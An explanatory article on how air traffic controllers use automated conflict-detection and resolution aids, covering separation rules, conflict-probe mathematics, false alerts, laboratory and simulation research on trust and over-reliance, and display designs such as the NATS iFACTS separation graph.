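# How air traffic controllers use automated aids that detect conflicts and suggest resolutions

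## What controllers do and what the aids add

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a required distance apart. En route controllers do this between the climb from one airport and the descent to another, working in large control centres and following the traffic on radar displays. Software has monitored the same traffic for several decades. The oldest form raises an alarm when two aircraft are about to come too close. Later forms predict such encounters up to twenty minutes ahead, check an instruction before the controller gives it, or propose a manoeuvre. Psychologists, service providers and accident investigators have asked how controllers use these aids, and whether controllers trust them too little or too much. These groups disagree partly because their methods measure different things.

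### Working a sector

A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a team of two handles each. In a team, the radar controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each flight will cross the boundary. Staffing varies. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders, in *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, allow one, two or three people to work a sector, with no absolute division of tasks. *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, from Europe's air traffic research partnership, SESAR JU, describes how some European teams have tried sharing one planner between two radar controllers.

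Two aircraft en route normally need either 5 nautical miles between them horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that, and permits 3 miles in some areas with good radar coverage. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required distance, and a conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close a 5-mile gap in 19 seconds.

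*The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the controller's routine as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. The controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two and tries to check every one at least once a minute. If two aircraft seem likely to pass within the minimum separation plus a small buffer, the controller may assign a new level, heading or speed, or offer a shortcut.

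A case in SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* shows how the two controllers divide this work. A flight approaches at 32,000 feet, and its pilot wants to climb to 40,000. The planning controller sees another aircraft at 40,000 feet leaving by the same point, so plans an exit at 38,000. The planner then notices crossing traffic at 36,000 and advises an initial climb to only 34,000. Minutes later the radar controller sees that the aircraft is climbing fast enough, consults the planner and clears it to 38,000. The planner then obtains a shortcut from the next sector, and the flight is able to climb to 40,000 feet. The path changed three times within one sector after the first clearance, which makes it hard for software to predict.

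To keep track of such changes, controllers long relied on flight progress strips, slips of paper that show each flight's route, level and times and on which controllers mark their instructions. The FAA's current *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* requires American en route teams to use an electronic aircraft list as their main source of flight data. They still post strips for flights outside radar control, for flight plans missing from the system and whenever they think a strip is necessary. The list is part of the same tool as the conflict prediction software, so even controllers who ignore the predictions use that tool all day.

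### The aids, by how far ahead they look

The short-term conflict alert, called Conflict Alert in the United States, warns of a loss of separation up to about two minutes ahead. It mostly extends each aircraft's current radar track in a straight line. EUROCONTROL (2017), the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, justifies the alert on the grounds that human attention is selective and people can miss a conflict. It classes the alert as a safety net, which means that its sole purpose is safety and that centres must disregard it when calculating how much traffic a sector can take.

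A tactical tool covers roughly the next five to eight minutes and serves the radar controller. According to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, the controller may select two aircraft to see how closely they will pass, or the tool may flag pairs automatically. The page states that when the tool shows no warning, controllers can be sure that no potential conflict exists at that time. Taken literally, this contradicts the page's advice to avoid over-reliance, meaning trust beyond the tool's actual accuracy. The page gives that advice because versions that use only radar data are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose speed may change by more than 100 knots.

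The conflict probe, software for medium-term conflict detection, looks further ahead, comparing predicted flight paths up to about 20 minutes in advance. The planning controller is its main user. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) describes the aim as a move from reactive control to planning, in which the planner removes problems at the sector boundary before they reach the radar controller.

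A trial plan, or what-if probe, uses the same software to test a clearance that the controller has not yet given. The software builds a temporary path, checks it against the other traffic and shows the result beside the present situation. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* (2025) lists several reasons why a controller might not use one: the result can take a few seconds, the check requires an extra input, and some versions handle only changes of level. If the underlying probe often gives false alarms, the what-if result is unreliable too.

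A resolution advisory goes further and names a specific manoeuvre. Some tactical tools can suggest, for example, that one aircraft turn 10 degrees to the right. In the United States, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) noted that no FAA system then gave controllers explicit instructions. A halfway form, planned in Europe and described in the eATM Portal's *Enhanced ATC System Support to the Tactical Controller*, is a display that marks which levels are free and which are occupied, and leaves the choice to the controller.

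Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft when they use these aids. "Ensure separation" is the first duty the FAA lists for both the radar controller and the planning controller. When a short-term alert appears, the FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route* requires the controller to evaluate the reason without delay and take appropriate action, and EUROCONTROL imposes nearly the same duty. The FAA allows more latitude for a probe alert, which the controller should act on as early as practical, given other priorities. It also forbids controllers to use the probe's map of predicted paths for radar separation. However, controllers may not try to alter an aircraft's flight path when its pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to a cockpit advisory, which is an instruction from the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system.

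### Inside a conflict probe

Implementations differ, but the sequence is much the same everywhere.

1. The software predicts a path for each aircraft in position, height and time. The American probe uses the current flight plan, forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and radar tracks.
2. It adds a margin for uncertainty. The distance that triggers an alert may therefore be larger than the legal minimum.
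3. It compares the paths in pairs. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, although simple filters can dismiss most of them, such as those that stay at different levels.
4. It notifies the planning controller of pairs that might come too close. In the demonstrator that Dehn, Lowe and Hill (2007), in *First ATC Support Tools Implementation (FASTI)*, studied for EUROCONTROL, a graph plotted each pair by the minutes left and the predicted minimum distance.
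5. It updates the prediction when a controller enters a new clearance or when an aircraft departs from its expected path.

According to SKYbrary, after the fourth step the planner can ignore the conflict because it will probably resolve itself, remove it by changing the conditions at which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or pass it to the radar controller. Ignoring a probe alert can therefore be correct procedure, so the number of alerts without a response is weak evidence of whether controllers value the tool.

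The fifth step depends on someone typing in each clearance. If the radar controller clears an aircraft to a new level by voice and nobody enters it, the probe keeps predicting the old path. An earlier edition of the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, written for a predecessor called URET, cautioned that outdated entries could mislead neighbouring sectors as well as the sector at fault.

### Two aircraft, fifteen minutes apart

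Suppose aircraft A flies east at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. Aircraft B, at the same level, starts 120 miles east and 116 miles south of A and flies north at the same speed. B reaches the crossing point after 14.5 minutes and A after 15, so B passes in front.

Let **d** be the position of B relative to A at the start, and **v** the velocity of B relative to A. If both aircraft hold course and speed, their distance after *t* minutes is |**d** + **v***t*|. It is smallest at

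*t*\* = −(**d** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance at that moment is |**d** + **v***t*\*|. Here **d** = (120, −116) miles and **v** = (−8, 8) miles per minute. The products are **d** · **v** = −1,888 and **v** · **v** = 128, so the closest approach comes after 14.75 minutes. By then the relative position has shrunk to (2, 2), a distance of 2.8 miles, and the pair is in conflict.

Alam, Lokan and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Computational Analysis of Tactical Controller Tool*, describe a version of this calculation that also gives the conflict's duration. The software sets the horizontal distance equal to the separation minimum and solves the resulting quadratic equation for the times at which the aircraft lose and regain separation. If the equation has no real solution, there is no conflict. The software does the same for height and alerts only if the two intervals overlap. For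 A and B, which share a level, the horizontal interval lasts about 44 seconds, from 14.39 to 15.11 minutes.

If B flies 3% faster, at 494 knots, the closest approach becomes 5.3 miles and there is no conflict, but if B flies 3% slower, the two aircraft pass 0.3 miles apart. A 14-knot error in the forecast wind along B's track is enough to produce either result, so at this range the same alert could precede anything from a near-collision to a legal pass.

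The same speed error has less effect over a shorter time. If both aircraft fly exactly as predicted until six minutes before their closest approach, and B then speeds up by 3%, the gap is 3.8 miles. If B speeds up two minutes before, the gap is 3.2 miles, which is still plainly a conflict. Errors in speed accumulate with time, so they affect a probe more than a short-term alert, because the probe looks about ten times as far ahead.

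A wider margin helps a probe avoid missing conflicts, but it also produces more alerts. Suppose a probe alerts whenever the predicted gap between two aircraft is under 8 miles, and passing distances are spread evenly. Even with perfect prediction, three in eight alerts would concern pairs that would have kept the required 5 miles apart. Real conflicts are also rare among the pairs the software compares, so even a small error rate per pair can make most alerts false.

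A shorter horizon does not always help, however. Alam and colleagues tested a tactical tool on simulated traffic, using an evolutionary algorithm to find the scenarios in which it made the most errors. Over thirty generations, the tool gave 28,100 false alarms with an eight-minute look-ahead, 19,730 with seven, 19,660 with six and 26,740 with five. They attributed the poor result at five minutes to climbing and descending aircraft, because the tool assumed a standard climb instead of the actual one and the short window may have cut off the point at which an aircraft would level out. Because the algorithm selected for failure, these totals are stress-test results and do not show how often false alarms would occur at a working centre. False alarms clustered among climbing aircraft, among tracks converging at 90 degrees or more, and among predicted conflicts that lasted under 45 seconds or lay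 near the 5-mile boundary. A and B are in level flight, but their conflict still fits two of these categories because they cross at 90 degrees and it lasts 44 seconds.

In this example, a trial plan is more reliable for testing a change in altitude than a slight change in speed. If the controller tests a clearance that puts B 1,000 feet lower well before the crossing, an error in speed no longer matters. If the controller tests a slight change in speed, the predicted improvement may be no larger than the error in the prediction, so SKYbrary advises against using the tool when the outcome depends on a mile or two.

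### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A false alert is an alert for a loss of separation that would not have happened. For example, if the probe flags A and B, but B flies 3% faster than forecast and so stays clear of A, the alert was false. A nuisance alert is technically correct but of no use, for instance because the controller has already acted. If the radar controller had just told B to descend, an alert based on B staying level would have been a nuisance.

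Other sources distinguish false alerts from nuisance alerts differently. EUROCONTROL reserves "false" for alerts that correspond to no situation needing attention, such as those caused by radar reflections or by a single aircraft appearing as two tracks. It calls an alert a nuisance if the software applied its rules correctly but the result was operationally inappropriate. Under that definition, a correctly computed prediction that doesn't come true would probably count as a nuisance. Alam and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each study used.

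A predicted conflict is also hard to verify in a working sector, because the controller intervenes and nobody learns whether the aircraft would have lost separation. In a simulation, the experimenter can let the aircraft fly on and see whether they lose separation.

### Five meanings of adoption

The claim that controllers have adopted an aid may mean that a centre has installed it, that it is switched on, or that controllers consult it, follow it, or see its advice and override it. Overriding advice is a kind of adoption because controllers must first consider the advice.

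Control centres can install a tool long after it first works. EUROCONTROL wrote requirements for a conflict probe in 1998 and ran simulations in 1999 and 2000. According to SKYbrary, field trials then led to the conclusion that the tool needed more refinement. A European programme to bring such tools into control centres ran from 2005 to 2012.

An aid may be installed but turned off. An older FAA order authorised facility managers to turn off the display of Conflict Alert at selected sectors. Controllers can also stop the American probe for a single aircraft, although they must normally restart it before handing the aircraft over.

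Consultation leaves the least evidence, because a computer can log the input that a trial plan requires but not a glance at a list of alerts. Dehn and colleagues studied it by interviewing and observing controllers as they worked through tasks on a demonstrator. This method can show how controllers reason with a probe, but not how often they would look at it on an ordinary shift, and Dehn and colleagues accept that some of their findings reflect that particular demonstrator.

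An instruction that comes after an alert doesn't necessarily show that the controller followed the alert, because the controller may have decided on the instruction before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched recorded alerts with radio traffic and found that controllers who acted had most often done so before the alert. Under the FAA's rules, a controller who suppresses a Conflict Alert acknowledges it and signifies that appropriate action has been or will be taken. But a suppression recorded in a log could mean that the controller followed the alert, overrode it or simply switched it off.

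| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Following and overriding, at error rates the experimenter sets | Whether a centre would install the aid or controllers would switch it on |
| Display studies | How quickly and accurately controllers read the aid when they consult it | Whether they would consult it in ordinary work |
| Simulations | Following and overriding on repeatable traffic; consultation, with eye tracking or logged inputs | Whether controllers free to choose would switch it on |
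| Recorded responses | Whether the alert was on, and what the controller did before and after it | Whether the controller looked at it, and why he or she acted |
| Field observation | Whether the aid is on and how controllers consult it | Whether it changed a decision, unless the controller explains |
| Testimony | Installation, and the other four as people remember them | Reliable rates |
| Accident investigations | Potentially all five, for a single event | How often the same behaviour ends harmlessly |

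## Trust and reliance when a detection aid makes errors: theory and laboratory tests

In the laboratory, an experimenter can choose how often an aid is wrong and whether it misses conflicts or raises false alerts. Psychologists have therefore been able to study whether people respond more slowly to a fallible aid's alerts, check the traffic more often, or carry on as if the aid were always right.

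### Theories of trust

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse and disuse. They defined misuse as relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it and misses its errors. They defined disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped, and named false alarms as a common cause. They partly blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous event is.

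John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argued that people misuse automation when their trust exceeds its ability and disuse it when their trust falls short. Trust that matches an aid's ability also has to be specific, so a controller would believe a conflict probe about two aircraft cruising at the same level but doubt it about a pair in which one is climbing. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that only partly determines behaviour. A controller may trust a probe and still check its alerts, because a glance at the radar takes little effort.

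*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Controllers in a busy sector work under these conditions, and while they are talking to pilots and coordinating with neighbouring sectors, they have good reason to leave the search for conflicts to the software.

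Joachim Meyer (2001, 2004) separated two kinds of dependence on a warning system: compliance, which is how people respond when it gives an alert, and reliance, which is how they behave when it is silent. According to *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), false alerts should lower compliance, so that people respond late or not at all. Misses, real events that the aid fails to flag, should lower reliance, so that people watch the raw data themselves and do worse on their other tasks. If compliance and reliance are independent, frequent false alerts will make a controller slower to act on the next alert but won't change how the controller scans the sector when the alert list is empty.

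### Rare conflicts and false alerts

How much compliance an aid deserves depends on how rare conflicts are. Suppose a probe compares 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are really in conflict. It catches 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. On average it gives 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, or 59 in all, and only 16% of them are true. In general, if a share *p* of the pairs is in conflict, and the aid flags a share *h* of the conflicts and a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are true is

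*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The aid in this example classifies 95% of pairs correctly. If half of all pairs were in conflict, 95% of its alerts would be true. The share of true alerts in the example is low only because conflicts are rare.

The probe is right much more often when it stays silent. The 941 pairs it doesn't flag contain half a conflict on average, so its silence is correct 99.95% of the time. A controller whose trust matched these figures would treat an alert as a reason to look and silence as strong evidence that there is no conflict. In Meyer's terms, this is low compliance with high reliance. An over-reliant controller behaves the same way, and an observer could not easily tell the two apart until the aid missed a conflict. Even 99.95% accuracy doesn't justify giving up the scan. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, so a probe that misses one conflict in every 2,000 pairs will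 miss a conflict in about one in ten such traffic situations.

Designers trade misses against false alerts by moving the alert threshold. The standard model of this tradeoff, signal detection theory, assumes that the evidence for a conflict varies between pairs of aircraft along two bell curves, one for real conflicts and one for all other pairs. If the curves have equal width, their means are 3.29 standard deviations apart for an aid as accurate as the one above, and the threshold then determines both error rates.

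| Alert threshold | Conflicts missed, of 10 | False alerts, from 990 other pairs | All alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 166 | 176 | 6% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 49.5 | 59 | 16% |
| High | 2 | 7 | 15 | 53% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 0.4 more conflicts and adds about 116 false alerts, or roughly 290 for each extra conflict. Wickens and Colcombe observe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically still set the threshold low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alert. Only better prediction, which moves the two curves further apart, can reduce misses and false alerts together.

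The invented figures are close to those of a real probe. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) draws on engineering tests of the FAA's conflict probe, which used traffic recorded at the Washington and Chicago centres. The engineers had changed the flights' times to create enough conflicts. Depending on the centre and the settings, the probe caught 91% to 99% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 3.5% to 12.6% of the other encounters. Between 10% and 25% of its alerts were true.

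Some of the improvement within that range is real. Software changes cut false alerts at Washington from about nine to four for every true one. The share of true alerts at Chicago also doubled, but the engineers had changed what they counted there by excluding encounters in which a flight was well off its assigned route. The scoring was also strict. An alert counted as false if the two aircraft passed 5.1 miles apart, although many controllers would have wanted to watch such a pair. When the engineers gave partial credit for these near-conflicts, the best figure for Washington rose from 20% to 35%.

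Rein and colleagues also looked for the accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, and fitted a line relating the benefit to the aid's accuracy. The line reached zero benefit at 65% accuracy. An earlier, less formal synthesis by Wickens and Dixon put the figure at 70%.

The 65% figure is a weak standard for a conflict probe. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the twelve experiments, both from the same research group, found that an aid did harm, and without them there would be no crossing point. The probe's accuracy is also uncertain, because it depends on how engineers count the pairs of aircraft it correctly did not flag. If they credit the probe for every such pair, including pairs more than 20 miles apart, its best score at Washington is 96%.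 Without that credit, the score is 19%. Rein and colleagues concluded that they could not set a criterion until controllers had helped define which encounters matter.

### False alerts against misses

Dixon and colleagues tested Meyer's predictions directly, with 32 undergraduates on a task unrelated to aircraft. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures (values outside a permitted range). One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right on 60% of the 80 trials. One of the imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alerts, and the other gave no false alerts but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

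The results for compliance fitted the theory. Students with the perfect aid responded to a true alert in 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone aid in 0.37 seconds, so misses did not make students doubt the alerts. Students with the false-alert aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge before agreeing. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

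The results for reliance did not fit. The aid that gave false alerts never missed a failure, so silence always meant that nothing had failed, and the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials when no alert came. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alert damages trust in the whole system because it is more noticeable than a miss, which may pass undetected. A simpler possibility is that students who looked at the gauge early were preparing for an alert that was almost certain to come, since this aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider a version of this explanation but doubt it, because preparation should have made responses faster.

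Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots in 2007. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a small cockpit display of nearby traffic, with an alert for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. For the first group of twelve, the plain on-off alert caught 78% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 29% of the other aircraft. For a second group of twelve, a lower threshold raised these figures to 91% and 47%. The second group detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better. In some conditions they responded about a second later, a small cry-wolf effect, but Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped because a conflict becomes clearer as it develops. They say they cannot fully explain why the improvement was so large.

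The results of the two experiments therefore differ on which error does more harm. One difference in the experiments is that 56% of the students' alerts were true, compared with about 72% for the pilots' on-off alert. Both figures are high because about half of the events in each experiment were real. If the pilots' second aid had monitored traffic in which one pair in a hundred was in conflict, only 2% of its alerts would have been true. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low threshold but warn against extending the advice to systems in which the dangerous event is extremely rare. Conflicts are extremely rare in air traffic control, so their result is poor evidence that controllers would tolerate a probe with many false alerts.

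### Controllers with a failing aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about an aircraft's path. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

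This is the clearest laboratory evidence of over-reliance among professionals, because it compares controllers' performance using the aid with their own unaided skill. An aid that misses a conflict can leave a controller no worse off if the controller keeps searching. Here detection fell below the manual level, so the aid must have changed how the controllers searched or what they concluded when it gave no alert. But the finding concerns one conflict, and it doesn't show that the aid made controllers worse overall.

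Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared misses with false alerts when some aircraft manoeuvred freely and controllers were responsible for separating only the rest. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. When the automation was imperfect, their performance dropped significantly and they felt more confident about working without it. Misses seemed to do more harm than false alerts, but the difference was only marginally significant.

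Rovira and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements and found that controllers looked at the freely manoeuvring aircraft about equally whichever kind of automation they had. This is weak evidence about over-reliance because the controllers were not responsible for those aircraft. It matters more whether they spent less time checking the aircraft they did have to separate.

In a 2010 journal article, the same pair reported the only air traffic control experiment among the twelve that Rein and colleagues pooled. Certified controllers worked with an aid that caught every conflict but gave one false alert for every three true ones, or with an aid that gave no false alerts but missed a third of the conflicts. Rein and colleagues calculated that the first aid improved performance over the manual level by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate and statistically significant benefit. The second improved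 it by 0.07, which is practically nothing. For these controllers, misses were worse than false alerts, the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues found with students.

An aid can improve average detection while making controllers much worse at detecting the conflicts it misses. Suppose controllers working by hand detect 90% of conflicts in time. With an aid, they detect 99% of the conflicts it flags but only 30% of those it misses. If the aid flags 95% of conflicts, the controllers detect 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 96%. The aid makes the sector safer overall, but each conflict it misses is much more dangerous than it would be without the aid. If the aid flags only two-thirds of conflicts, detection drops to 76% and the controllers would do better without it. With these invented figures, the aid improves overall detection only if it flags more than about 87% of conflicts. Experiments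 on the same aid may therefore lead to opposite conclusions if one reports overall performance and another reports the response to a single conflict that the aid misses.

General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had used higher levels were less able to detect collisions. Sethumadhavan attributed this to automation taking the controller out of the decision, which makes it hard to take back control.

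Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 participants who used one or both of two automated aids. The simpler aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses for the participant to resolve, while the more advanced aid resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once.

| Aids provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
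|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution only | Resolution | – |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

Working highlights helped participants notice 23.6 seconds sooner that the resolution software had failed, compared with participants who had no highlighting. Participants did worst when the highlighting itself failed, although it was the simpler form of automation. Bowden and colleagues infer that participants had come to depend on the highlights to direct their attention.

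This agrees with Metzger and Parasuraman's finding, twenty years earlier and in a much smaller sample, that people who have a detection aid tend to miss the conflict it misses. It is inconsistent with the simple rule that more automation means worse failures. An aid that only points out conflicts can still do harm, even though it leaves every decision to the controller, because a controller who looks only where it points is no longer searching for other conflicts.

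### How well the results apply to control centres

Critics can object that the samples are small and often unrepresentative. Dixon and colleagues had about eight students in each group, and Wickens and Colcombe compared two groups of twelve. Marginal differences, such as the one Rovira and Parasuraman found between misses and false alerts, might not replicate. Bowden and colleagues had enough participants to measure a single failure, but probably few if any were working controllers, who are hard to recruit in such numbers.

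Experiments with students may overstate or understate how much an aid would help controllers. Rein and colleagues note that novices do badly without help, so even a poor aid improves their results. Controllers already detect conflicts well, and an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might interrupt them more than it helps. But controllers also get far more training and experience with a tool than laboratory participants do, so they can learn where it tends to fail. Rein and colleagues expect this knowledge to limit the harm from an unreliable aid and increase the benefit from a reliable one. The experiments with qualified controllers partly address this uncertainty, because they found both a benefit from reliable aids and harm from unreliable ones.

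A second difficulty is that the aids failed far more often than installed ones do. Dixon and colleagues chose a high failure rate because participants in earlier experiments had typically met only two or three more errors of one kind than of the other, too few to separate the effects of misses from those of false alerts. The high rate probably makes the laboratory result for misses too optimistic, since people who have just seen an aid miss something have a reason to keep checking. A controller may work for months without noticing a miss. Bowden and colleagues came closer to that situation by having the aid fail only once, and they found a large effect.

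In most of the laboratory experiments, a smaller share of the aid's alerts were false than with real aids. Between a quarter and just under half were false in the experiments by Dixon and colleagues, Wickens and Colcombe, and Rovira and Parasuraman, compared with 75% to 90% for the FAA's probe. If false alerts reduce compliance in proportion to their number, the experiments understate the problem. However, in a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes, one of those pooled by Rein and colleagues, students did a visual search task much better with an aid than without it, even though only 23% of its alerts were true. But the task was highly artificial, and the students had nothing else to do. Recordings from working centres are a better test of whether controllers ignore true alerts after many false ones.

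Laboratory sessions are also short, and nobody is in danger. Dixon and colleagues' 80 trials took 40 minutes, and participants were paid $9 an hour plus bonuses. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, since real danger may make a controller check more carefully, but years of uneventful shifts may make them check less carefully. Wickens and Colcombe accept that their tracking task probably demanded more visual attention than real flying and that their conflicts came too often. They ask for tests in more realistic simulators. Rein and colleagues ask for realistic air traffic control simulations that deliberately vary the aid's accuracy.

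*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes an FAA attempt to find the lowest accuracy at which a conflict probe still helps controllers. Eight certified controllers, with an average of 26 years' experience, each worked a simulated Indianapolis sector alone in twelve 50-minute runs. The probe's accuracy was meant to vary from run to run, but a set-up error left the key settings unchanged throughout, so the experiment could not answer the question. The controllers did accept a probe less accurate than the one then in service, provided that its alerts appeared on the radar display. They also took less than half as long to correct a poorly chosen altitude clearance when the alerts appeared there. However, they belonged to the national user team for the system that contains the probe, and may have been more willing than other controllers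 to tolerate its faults.

But observers watching over the controllers' shoulders rated the controllers' awareness of the traffic lower when the alerts were on the radar display, because the controllers reacted to the probe instead of detecting conflicts on their own. The probe's alerts were often false, which suggests that frequent false alerts do not prevent over-reliance. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, suspect that a similar trade-off was behind losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012, when the detection tool was working as designed. In their account, controllers who spend time examining the tool's candidate conflicts have less time to search the rest of the sector.

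## Lists, graphs and sounds: studies of how conflict information is displayed

A conflict prediction helps only if the controller notices it, sees which two aircraft it concerns and works out what to do. Control centres have shown predictions in text lists, on graphs and on the radar picture, and they use sounds for the most urgent alerts. The format affects all three steps, as well as how easily the controller can find a conflict the software has missed.

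### One conflict in four displays

In the earlier example, aircraft A (say, American 214) is flying east and aircraft B (say, United 1590) is flying north at the same level. They will pass 2.8 miles apart in 14.75 minutes.

In a text list, each flight has its own row. In URET, the predecessor of the current American tool, the rows for A and B would each contain a red 1, meaning one predicted conflict. If the controller sorted the list by call sign, A would be near the top among the American Airlines flights and B near the bottom among the United flights. Sorting by time in the sector might bring the two rows closer together, but they would move as other flights came and went. In *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, a study of URET for the FAA, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) point out that the list did not show which aircraft were in conflict with each other. Four flights with red 1s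 could be paired in three ways, and the controller had to open a separate map to find the right one.

A graph of predicted separation against time has one symbol for each pair of aircraft. The symbol for A and B would be at about 14 minutes on the horizontal axis and 2.8 miles on the vertical axis, with both call signs beside it. The controller can see at once whether another conflict will happen sooner or bring two aircraft closer together. But the graph doesn't show where the aircraft will meet or what other traffic will be near them.

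A conflict marked on the radar picture appears alongside the surrounding traffic. The marking colours the two aircraft and may draw their paths to the point where they will pass, so the controller can see whether a turn would send one of them towards a third. A simple marking doesn't show how much time is left or how close the aircraft will come. It also suits warnings given shortly before a conflict better than earlier ones, because aircraft that are still far apart may not both be on the controller's screen. In the example, A and B are 167 miles apart at the start.

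With a solution-space diagram, the controller selects one aircraft and sees which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. Let **d** be the position of B relative to A, as before, **w** the velocity of B, and **u** a velocity that A might fly. Seen from B, aircraft A moves in the direction **u** − **w**. The two lose separation if that line passes within 5 miles of B, which happens when the angle between **u** − **w** and **d** is smaller than

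arcsin(5 / |**d**|)

At 167 miles this angle is 1.7 degrees. If A keeps its speed, the diagram would shade every heading from 1.5 degrees right of the present one to 5.4 degrees left of it. If A keeps its heading, it would shade every speed from 468 to 527 knots. Each additional aircraft adds a shaded area, and whatever is left unshaded is free of conflict.

The diagram also shows that fewer headings remain available as the aircraft get closer. Two minutes before the closest approach, the shaded headings run from 11 degrees right to 40 degrees left. But the sharp edges of the shaded area can mislead. At the start, a right turn of 2 degrees looks sufficient, yet if B flies 14 knots slower than forecast, A has to turn more than 3 degrees.

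### Three colours on the British graph

NATS, which provides en route control in the United Kingdom, includes a graph of separation against time in its iFACTS tools. Pember and Roberts (2011) describe the design in a NATS patent application, *Air traffic control*. Every six seconds, the software uses new radar positions to predict each aircraft's path about 20 minutes ahead. It places an ellipse around each future position that should contain the aircraft with 95% probability. The graph plots the distance between the edges of two aircraft's ellipses, which Pember and Roberts call the minimum guaranteed separation. If the ellipses took up 2 miles of the gap between A and B, the pair's symbol would be at 0.8 miles instead of 2.8.

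The software ignores pairs that will stay more than 20 miles apart and sorts the rest into three classes.

| Class | Colour | Condition | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached | Red | Guaranteed separation is under 5 miles | Change the level or route of at least one aircraft |
| Not assured | Yellow | Guaranteed separation is 5 to 20 miles, but the aircraft are not both on headings that keep them 5 miles apart | Put both aircraft on suitable headings |
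| Assured | Green | Guaranteed separation is 5 to 20 miles, and both aircraft are on headings that keep them 5 miles apart | Nothing |

The difference between yellow and green depends on how the aircraft navigate. An aircraft that follows its own route may stray up to 5 miles from the centre line, whereas a pilot can hold an assigned heading closely. If the controller puts both aircraft on headings and enters this, the symbol turns green within six seconds. Earlier descriptions of the tool called the middle class "uncertain". Pember and Roberts object that this left the controller with a puzzle, and their own classes are meant to show which kind of action is necessary.

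The shape of each symbol shows whether the aircraft are meeting head-on, crossing, or following one another. In one example, a red symbol with two parallel arrows at 2.5 minutes and 1 mile means that one aircraft is catching up with another and they will lose separation in 2.5 minutes. For yellow and green symbols, the horizontal axis shows the time of closest approach instead, so the controller has to remember the difference when comparing colours.

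Red also marks some pairs that would pass legally. If B flies 3% faster than forecast, it clears A by 5.3 miles, but the graph would subtract the same 2-mile allowance and show 3.3 miles in red. A green symbol may stay green for a while if the controller sends an aircraft back to its own route without entering the change. The software partly guards against this by adding a white symbol when radar shows an aircraft has left its predicted path.

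A second display, for climbs and descents, plots height against distance for one selected aircraft. In Pember and Roberts's example, the selected aircraft is climbing to 34,000 feet, and another aircraft should be at 33,000 feet when the two meet. The display marks every level from 30,000 to 33,000 feet, because the other aircraft has clearance to climb through them and might do so late. The controller can therefore plan a separation that holds even if the predicted climb is wrong. The patent application gives reasons for these designs but reports no test with controllers.

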